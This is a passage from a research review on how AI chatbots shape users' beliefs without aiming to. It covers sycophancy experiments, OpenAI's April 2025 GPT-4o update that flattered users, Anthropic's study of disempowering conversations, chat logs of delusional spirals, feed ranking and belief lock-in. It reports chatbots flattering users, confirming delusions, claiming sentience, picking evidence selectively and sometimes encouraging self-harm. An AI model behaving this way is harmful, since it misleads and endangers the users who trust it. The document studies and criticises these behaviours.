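Related experiments had similar results. In a 2024 follow-up to the original study, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes on societal issues (cited in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024). *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes work in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model and more negative ones with a negatively skewed model. Longer suggestions may influence opinions more than single words do. That would fit the persuasion experiments, where models that supplied more material also changed more minds, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

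The slant can also affect people who never used the assistant. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies what readers infer from AI-assisted writing about who the writer is and what the writer thinks. Readers could misjudge the writers' opinions even if using the assistant had not changed those opinions.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy, which training on users' ratings can reinforce, is the other main case of influence without a persuasive goal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but on average the models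 took the writer's side in 51% of them.

They then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read a dispute from the same forum, imagined themselves as the writer, and received a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the supportive reply rated the writer's behaviour 2.04 points more justified than the other group did, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

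In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made one version sycophantic and checked that it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Compared with people who talked to the other version, those who talked to the sycophantic one felt more in the right, by 1.04 points (25%), and were less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points (10%). Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed these differences, so the effect isn't confined to people unusually trusting of AI.

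Nobody told the sycophantic model to discourage apologies. Its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kept users focused on themselves. If someone complains about a flatmate and the model says only that their anger is understandable, they have less reason to think of arguments for apologising, even though the model gave none against it.

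It is harder to tell which version of the chatbot caused the difference, because the experiments did not include a group that received no advice. They compared sycophantic replies with replies that challenged the user or at least did not side with them. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people more certain, or the other one may have made them less certain, and both probably happened. The distinction matters little to someone choosing between two chatbots, but it matters a great deal when estimating how much sycophancy changes what a person already believed.

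Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These real people showed the kind of preference that the training experiments had to build into their simulated users.

### Size, duration and awareness

The two groups of experiments use different scales, so their results can be compared only roughly. A difference of 1.04 points is 17% of the distance between 1 and 7, while the AI persuaders in the 2026 debating experiments shifted political opinions by about 14% of their scale. An agreeable chatbot with no aim of changing anyone's mind therefore seems to have as large an effect as some of the most persuasive systems researchers have tested.

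That probably overstates it. The persuaders were compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, while the sycophantic chatbot was compared with one that gave different advice. Cheng and colleagues also chose ambiguous conflicts so that people's views could shift more easily. And agreeing with someone about their own quarrel is easier than talking them out of a political opinion. A fairer conclusion is that unaimed influence can be large enough to matter when people most want reassurance.

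Much less is known about how long the effects last. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. In the 2026 study, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Jakesch and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes after a single session of writing or conversation, and Shen and colleagues had no follow-up either. If someone comes to see an argument with a friend differently after one session, the change might fade within days. But if the friendship ends because nobody apologised, that loss continues after the belief has faded. An assistant that agrees every day may also renew the effect (see the later section on dependence).

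In both groups, people seem largely unaware of what is happening. Google DeepMind asked participants in the policy experiments whether Gemini had given them a balanced and objective perspective. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini averaged 3.7 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.5 when it also used manipulative tactics. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot trusted it more than others trusted the rival chatbot. These ratings are indirect evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is taking sides and still find it helpful.

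The evidence so far on whether warnings help is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and sycophancy had its effect in both styles. But readers cannot tell from an AI label or a mechanical tone which way the text leans. A warning such as "This assistant tends to agree with whoever is typing" would be more useful, but it would need to be tested separately.

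### Short sessions and installed biases

Nearly all participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, and most conversations lasted about ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in both of their studies that few people would sit through a long, fact-filled political conversation with a chatbot in their own time. The persuasion figures therefore measure what a model can do with the kind of attentive listener that most campaigns will not have.

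This objection has less force against the sycophancy results, because people already ask chatbots about their quarrels without being paid. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. These experiments may instead understate the effect, because the researchers deliberately kept to low-stakes conflicts. An ethics committee would not let them test how an agreeable chatbot affects someone who is planning to stop taking essential medicine.

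A more serious limit for this report is that the researchers introduced the biases themselves, by choosing the writing assistant's opinion and making the chatbot sycophantic. The experiments can therefore isolate the last step, from text to belief, and they show that a model's text can change a person's mind without the model being instructed to change it. They don't show whether a slant in an ordinary product came from copied patterns or from selection in training. They also can't rule out planning, since a model instructed to agree might still predict what will please the user and choose its words accordingly.

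Matching the sycophantic chatbot to commercial models was the best attempt to close that gap. A stronger design would use the commercial models unaltered. Researchers could recruit people who have a real question, randomly assign them to discuss it with one of several models or think about it alone for the same length of time, and measure their beliefs before, afterwards and some months later. The group that thinks alone would show how much people's views change without a chatbot. Differences between the models would show how much of the influence depends on choices their developers made, knowingly or not.

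## What deployed systems show

In the laboratory trials, researchers chose the bias and measured its effect. Commercial products have biases that nobody added for a study, and the companies that run them have records of how the products behave with hundreds of millions of people. But those records rarely include what users believed beforehand or allow a comparison with similar people who used something else.

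### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the company had concluded the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

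In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that, besides flattering users, the new version of ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

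In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can be enough to do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply leads by

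0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

Training favours candour when *w* is below a third and flattery when it is above, even if everyone involved considers the ratings a minor addition.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The safety checks that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update based on their reactions.

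That A/B test had the same flaw as the reward it was supposed to check, because both depended on what users liked at the time. Unlike the shop owner, who never looked at the deceptive page the automated test installed, OpenAI's staff examined the winning version and had doubts about it, but they deferred to the users' approval.

Of the four sources of influence, selection in training has the most support in this account. The behaviour changed when the reward changed, in the direction that Williams and colleagues' simulated training would predict. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version that lacked only the new reward signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

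Copying from the training data is harder to rule out, because the newer data might have contributed. An instruction to flatter seems unlikely, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. The company says that its emergency change to the system prompt removed much of the harm. An instruction can therefore suppress the behaviour, but this doesn't mean that an instruction caused it. Neither account contains evidence of planning or reports a test for it. OpenAI also did not measure what any user came to believe during those few days.

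### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

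Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by leading them to think the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic needs above conservation when they don't really hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they might submit it because they are short of time.

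A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. At the severe level, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, or a user systematically hands over moral judgement or many kinds of decision. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

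| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

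Most often, users arrived with a false theory, such as that relatives and intelligence agencies were watching them or that they had a prophetic calling, and Claude endorsed it with words such as "CONFIRMED". Claude seldom invented the falsehoods itself. Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated as users built on each endorsement and asked for another. Conversations about values and actions were steadier, with users repeatedly asking for verdicts or ready-made messages.

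Anthropic stresses that these users asked for the answers and gave up their own judgement voluntarily, so they were not passive victims. That matters for blame, but the answers still influenced them. If a man asks whether his neighbours are spying on him and is told yes, the reply can make him surer that they are, even though he asked the question.

### Ratings, rewards and a rising trend

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions had a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average in each of the three categories.

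Users' approval disappeared when they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, writing "It wasn't me" or something similar. But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Unlike users who regret a message, those who still believe a falsehood have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

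People may also fail to notice what produced the belief. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority and intrusions into their privacy, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot politeness. A few who recognised a manipulative reply preferred it because it was comforting or convenient. Developers therefore can't rely on ratings from such users to catch manipulation.

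Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's own training rewards these replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, trained to predict raters' judgements and to favour honesty and harmlessness, to choose among the answers. Its choices did not much change the proportion of disempowering replies.

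This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the reward steadily pushes Claude towards such replies. It is weaker than it looks, because Sonnet 4.5 had presumably already been trained with similar rewards. If that training had strengthened a tendency to endorse whatever users say, it would appear in all 32 answers, so choosing among them would not reveal it.

Among rated conversations, the proportion with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People also talked about personal subjects more often over the year, though the proportion rose within those subjects too.

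The people who leave ratings may have changed as well. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. Anthropic says that its models have become less sycophantic with each generation. If so, increased flattery from Claude probably doesn't explain the trend, and a change in who rates conversations, or in what people discuss in them, becomes more plausible.

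### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner's silences are manipulative, and Claude says they are. Opus would probably flag the conversation. But a researcher couldn't tell whether her belief became less accurate without knowing something about the partner, who isn't in the conversation, or whether it changed at all without knowing what she thought beforehand. She might have reached the same conclusion without Claude, or dropped it by the next morning.

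The study also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. It found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for values in none. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people may not recognise the harm or return to the chat to report it. That is reasonable, but the figures can also include false positives. Someone who writes "You've opened my eyes" may be polite, playing a game, or glad to find agreement with a belief they have held for years.

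The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A judge who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

Even a perfect rating of a reply's severity would reveal little about what caused the reply. Claude could write "CONFIRMED" because it copied the style of conspiracy forums, learned that enthusiasm scores well, followed a user's instruction to play along, or predicted that the word would keep the user talking. Researchers who have only old transcripts cannot run the tests that would distinguish these causes.

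### Delusions in long conversations

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites two clinical sources on chatbots and delusions. Pierre and colleagues described a single patient. Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These reports show that doctors see such cases, but not how common they are among chatbot users, because many cases never reach a clinic and the notes don't record how many other patients used a chatbot without trouble.

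Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. Allan Brooks was among those who helped to find participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled each message using 28 categories, and in a sample its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time.

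About 15% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21% it presented itself as sentient. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, similar to Brooks's new mathematics. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A chatbot that imitated romantic fiction would return a user's affection, and so would one trained on the approval of people who like having their affection returned. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. In that case, at least, copied patterns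 are an obvious explanation for what the chatbot wrote.

Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. The paper concludes that such themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, but a correlation can't establish that. A user who is already attached to the chatbot will both write romantic messages and stay longer.

The most serious findings concern people in crisis. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Across the logs, the chatbot encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged it, 17% in one place and a third in another. These figures come from a group selected because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues had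 no logs from similar people who talked to a chatbot for months and came to no harm, and they describe their results as correlations.

*DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chat logs miss both the very long conversations and the emotional dynamics that matter for vulnerable users.

### How common it is, and who seeks such conversations

Only developers can supply rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people.

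The 560,000 people are users whose conversations OpenAI flagged for signs of illness, whatever the cause, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI points out that such symptoms occur in every human society. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or manic in a given week. The company also warns that when a condition is as rare as one case in 10,000, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

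Illness could also be what leads someone to talk to a chatbot. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, have grand ideas and want to talk about them at three in the morning, when only a chatbot will answer. A psychiatrist's notes would then record heavy chatbot use followed by a delusion, even if the chatbot contributed nothing. Delusions have also long incorporated the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires.

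This explanation accounts better for who has such conversations than for how models reply. OpenAI had clinicians compare responses to difficult mental-health conversations, and they found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians were judging replies to the same kind of conversation, so the difference came from the developer's choices. When a vulnerable person seeks confirmation, models may differ in whether they supply it or gently decline.

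No one has yet measured whether the person's belief then takes a different course. Brooks's case suggests it might, because he gave up his theory after Gemini contradicted it. But he chose when to ask, and he may have been ready to hear the answer. The same person could easily turn to a chatbot because he is unwell and become worse because it agrees with him.

### Ranked feeds

Social-media feeds have shaped what people read for much longer than chatbots have, and researchers have run field experiments on them. A typical ranking program predicts how likely a user is to like, click on or reply to each post, then ranks the posts by the combined prediction. It intends engagement in the functional sense, because it chooses posts for their predicted clicks, likes and replies. It doesn't need to represent the user's political beliefs, so any effect on them is a by-product.

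*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. Ranking amplified angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking program picked for them. Selecting posts for clicks therefore produced a result that neither the program nor its users intended.

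The evidence on whether this changes beliefs is mixed. In the best-known earlier study, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta around the 2020 US election to move some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of turning a ranked feed on as well as off. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on some current questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way showed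 no comparable shift. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

The asymmetry may help explain Meta's null result. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. An experiment that only switches ranking off after years of exposure could therefore find no effect, even if the feed had changed people's views earlier. This remains a conjecture for Facebook and Instagram, which had different content and programs.

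More direct changes to a feed's content can alter hostility towards the opposing party. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed participants either more or fewer of them. Feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is small for one person but could matter across an electorate.

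In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues chose the content themselves, so they measured how exposure affects readers, not what X's own algorithm would have shown them. Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm as it was and found that it promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. Random assignment establishes that the feed changed opinions, but not whether the algorithm ranked posts this way because conservative posts attracted clicks or because someone at the company had set it up to do so.

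### The comparison that is missing for chatbots

Records of chatbot use show that many people receive replies endorsing false beliefs, and roughly how often. To measure whether those replies change what people believe, researchers need a comparison group that was equally likely to have such conversations but talked to a different model. Developers create such groups whenever they run an A/B test. OpenAI ran one in April 2025, when some users tried the new GPT-4o before everyone else, but it recorded what they liked and how much they used it rather than their beliefs. OpenAI could have started to measure the effect on belief by asking both groups a few questions about topics they had discussed with ChatGPT.

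Studies of rare harms need very large groups. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis in a given week and that a new model raises this by a tenth, to 0.077%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, a study would need more than two million users in each group, even with no errors in diagnosis. No university could recruit that many people, but a company with 800 million weekly users could. Across all its users, the increase would mean 56,000 more people showing signs of psychosis in a given week, which is enough to be worth looking for.

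Such a test would compare the effects of two versions of a model. Researchers could identify the cause of a difference only if the versions differed in a single respect, such as whether users' ratings counted towards the reward. A company could hardly release a version that it expected to make people ill, but it could give half of its users a version trained without a suspect signal and check whether they ended up with better beliefs than the other half.

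## Dependence on AI for beliefs, and whether it could end in catastrophe

An A/B test can show that one version of a chatbot misleads people more than another, but it can't detect an error that both versions share. Somebody has to learn the truth from another source to notice such an error, and that becomes less likely as more people rely on a few similar systems for their beliefs. Some researchers think this reliance could contribute to a disaster even if no AI system aims to cause one.

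### Ordinary reliance and belief offloading

Epistemic dependence means relying on others for beliefs that one does not, or cannot, check. Nearly everyone depends on others in this way. A patient who takes a tablet for high blood pressure hasn't read the drug trials and couldn't judge them if she had. Relying on her doctor is reasonable because people independent of that doctor, including regulators and other doctors, check the trials, and because a doctor who is often wrong risks losing patients or a licence.

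*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a stronger form of dependence, in which a person hands an AI system part of the work of forming or keeping a belief. The paper gives three conditions. The person must adopt the belief at least partly because of how the system framed, synthesised or recommended it. They must then reason from the belief or act on it. Their later thinking and behaviour must also stay consistent with what the system said, even after the conversation has ended.

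Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help word a complaint to a romantic partner. If the chatbot only improves the wording, the person has offloaded a writing task. But the chatbot might add that the partner was inconsiderate. If the person then concludes that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument and goes on interpreting the partner's behaviour as disrespectful, all three conditions hold.

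Guingrich and her colleagues first require all three conditions, then allow that the first two may be enough and that the third marks when the belief becomes stable. The looser version seems better for thinking about harm, because someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may be in danger long before the belief is stable.

The conditions don't distinguish justified from unjustified reliance. The patient with high blood pressure would still meet all of them if she relied on her doctor instead of the chatbot. Guingrich and colleagues say that AI differs from ordinary testimony because the system generates or synthesises a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but a doctor making a diagnosis does that too. Whether anyone independent checks the source seems a better dividing line.

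They also contrast belief offloading with delegation, in which a person asks a system to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then decides for themselves. The system still affects the decision through the arguments it includes.

### How dependence magnifies a bias

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's claims are false, and users catch every false claim they check but believe whatever they don't check. A user who checks nine claims in ten wrongly believes 0.2% of the claims, while a user who checks one in ten wrongly believes 1.8%, nine times as many. These figures are the same whether the falsehoods came from an instruction, a copied pattern, selection in training or a plan.

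Errors also become more dangerous when many people rely on the same source. If a thousand voters each ask a different adviser a factual question, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about a hundred voters will be misinformed, but a misinformed majority is practically impossible. If they all ask one model with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number of misinformed voters is still a hundred, but there is a 10% chance that every voter is misinformed. Guingrich and colleagues call this kind of convergence an algorithmic monoculture, a term from earlier work on many decision-makers using the same algorithm.

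Changing one belief can also change others. A person might accept a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable and then believe what those sources report. The chatbot would then have affected hundreds of beliefs on subjects it never discussed.

A model's outputs can become training data for that model or its competitors. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became volatile and hostile. Users posted the conversations online and newspapers wrote about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the episode illustrates how unwanted behaviour can spread from one system to another through what people publish about it.

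### A sycophantic chatbot and a rational user

Allan Brooks became more certain of his theory over three weeks of agreeable chatbot replies. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that this might have happened even if he had reasoned well.

Their model has a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, and may make the evidence up. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her confidence using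 Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose vaccines are in fact safe. Each piece of evidence is then reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. The user starts at 50%, says she is worried and receives an alarming reply. Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous becomes

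(0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6.

She is now more likely to voice the same worry, and another alarming reply raises her confidence to about 69%. Each such reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, so twelve in a row raise her confidence past 99%. Chandra and colleagues count that level of confidence in a falsehood as a catastrophic spiral.

They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became certain of the falsehood. The other half became just as certain of the truth, because they had happened to voice it first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

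Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which of its two items to mention. When vaccines are safe, at least one of the two is alarming 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), while an item picked at random is alarming 40% of the time. A user who keeps voicing her worry to a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot will therefore hear more alarming facts than reassuring ones. With these numbers, anyone more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous will tend to become more sure, and three alarming replies at the start are enough to take a user past that point.

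Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She spiralled much less often. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she was still more likely to spiral than with an impartial chatbot, while heavier flattery was easier to spot. A chatbot limited to true statements misled her more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Some real users also continued to spiral despite their suspicions. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to suspect flattery from the chatbot that had encouraged his belief that he was trapped in a false universe.

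However, the paper's title overstates its result. The first user reasons correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot, so she is ideal only in a limited sense. A user with a correct model of the chatbot can't be misled often. If she starts at 50%, probability theory implies that she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. That is a small risk for one person, but 1% of a chatbot's users could be millions of people.

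Chandra and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either view, which is true of the conversation as a whole. In each round, however, it picks the reply that will most raise her confidence in what she has just said, which meets the functional definition of intention. The result doesn't depend on this intention, because a chatbot that merely matched its evidence to her last message, without representing her beliefs, would send equally persuasive replies. The model therefore isolates the effect of agreement, and the spiral follows whether the agreement came from users' ratings, copied text, an instruction or a plan.

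### Confidence without discovery

People don't update their beliefs by formula, so the model has to be tested on people. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a well-known puzzle from psychology. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess that the numbers go up in twos. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, it fits both the guess and the true rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong.

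Batista and Griffiths proved that when a chatbot draws its examples from each user's own theory, the average distribution of beliefs across users does not change. Each user still becomes more confident. They then had 557 people play three rounds of the puzzle with different versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
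| Showed sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instruction on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions. The random version had more dropouts than any other, which may have inflated its success rate. But even if every dropout had failed, the rate would have been about 25%.

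Nobody told the unmodified chatbot to agree with anyone, so this is better evidence of influence without an instruction than experiments in which researchers built in the bias. But it doesn't show where the influence came from. Training on ratings may have favoured agreeable examples, or the chatbot may have learned them from the many textbooks that include the puzzle and give examples like 8, 10, 12. The game took about five minutes and had little at stake, so it can't show whether someone with a serious worry would be equally easy to mislead.

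### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about a whole population rather than one user. Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from language models, so a belief can come back to the people who supplied it and look like independent confirmation.

In their mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures some unknown quantity, with random errors, and also consults an AI model that pools everyone's estimates. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 would mean treating the other party's stated confidence as being as reliable as one's own. If there are *N* − 1 people, one unit of the AI's confidence reaches each of them as λ₂ units and returns from all of them together as

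(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements bring everybody to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the number from 0.81 to 1.21, so a modest increase in trust can move a population from one outcome to the other.

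Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will not converge on exactly the true value, which is a weaker result than the inevitable lock-in to a false belief that they describe. If people's early errors are independent, most of them will cancel when the AI pools the estimates, and the group may settle very close to the truth. The outcome would be much worse if the early errors all pointed the same way, for example because everyone had started with the same slanted source. Qiu and colleagues also assume that people never realise the AI is repeating their own views to them. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

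They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model held opinions on a contested topic and consulted another copy as an expert. The expert knew only what the group believed. On all four topics they tried, the group ended up near one end of the scale. This result mostly shows how language models behave when researchers tell them to trust an authority.

### Reliance and diversity among real users

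Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between more than 167,000 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. If models and users reinforce each other's ideas, the variety of concepts in users' messages should fall, and it should fall faster after OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer data.

On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures showed less variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and can't say what caused the drops. The messages record what people asked about, which may differ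 from what they believed.

Opinion can become less diverse and more accurate at the same time, as it would if everyone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth changed their mind. AI can help with changes like that. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to argue against conspiracy theories in conversations with people who believed them. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Batista and Griffiths's version with random sequences also helped people, simply by showing them numbers that their own guesses would not have suggested.

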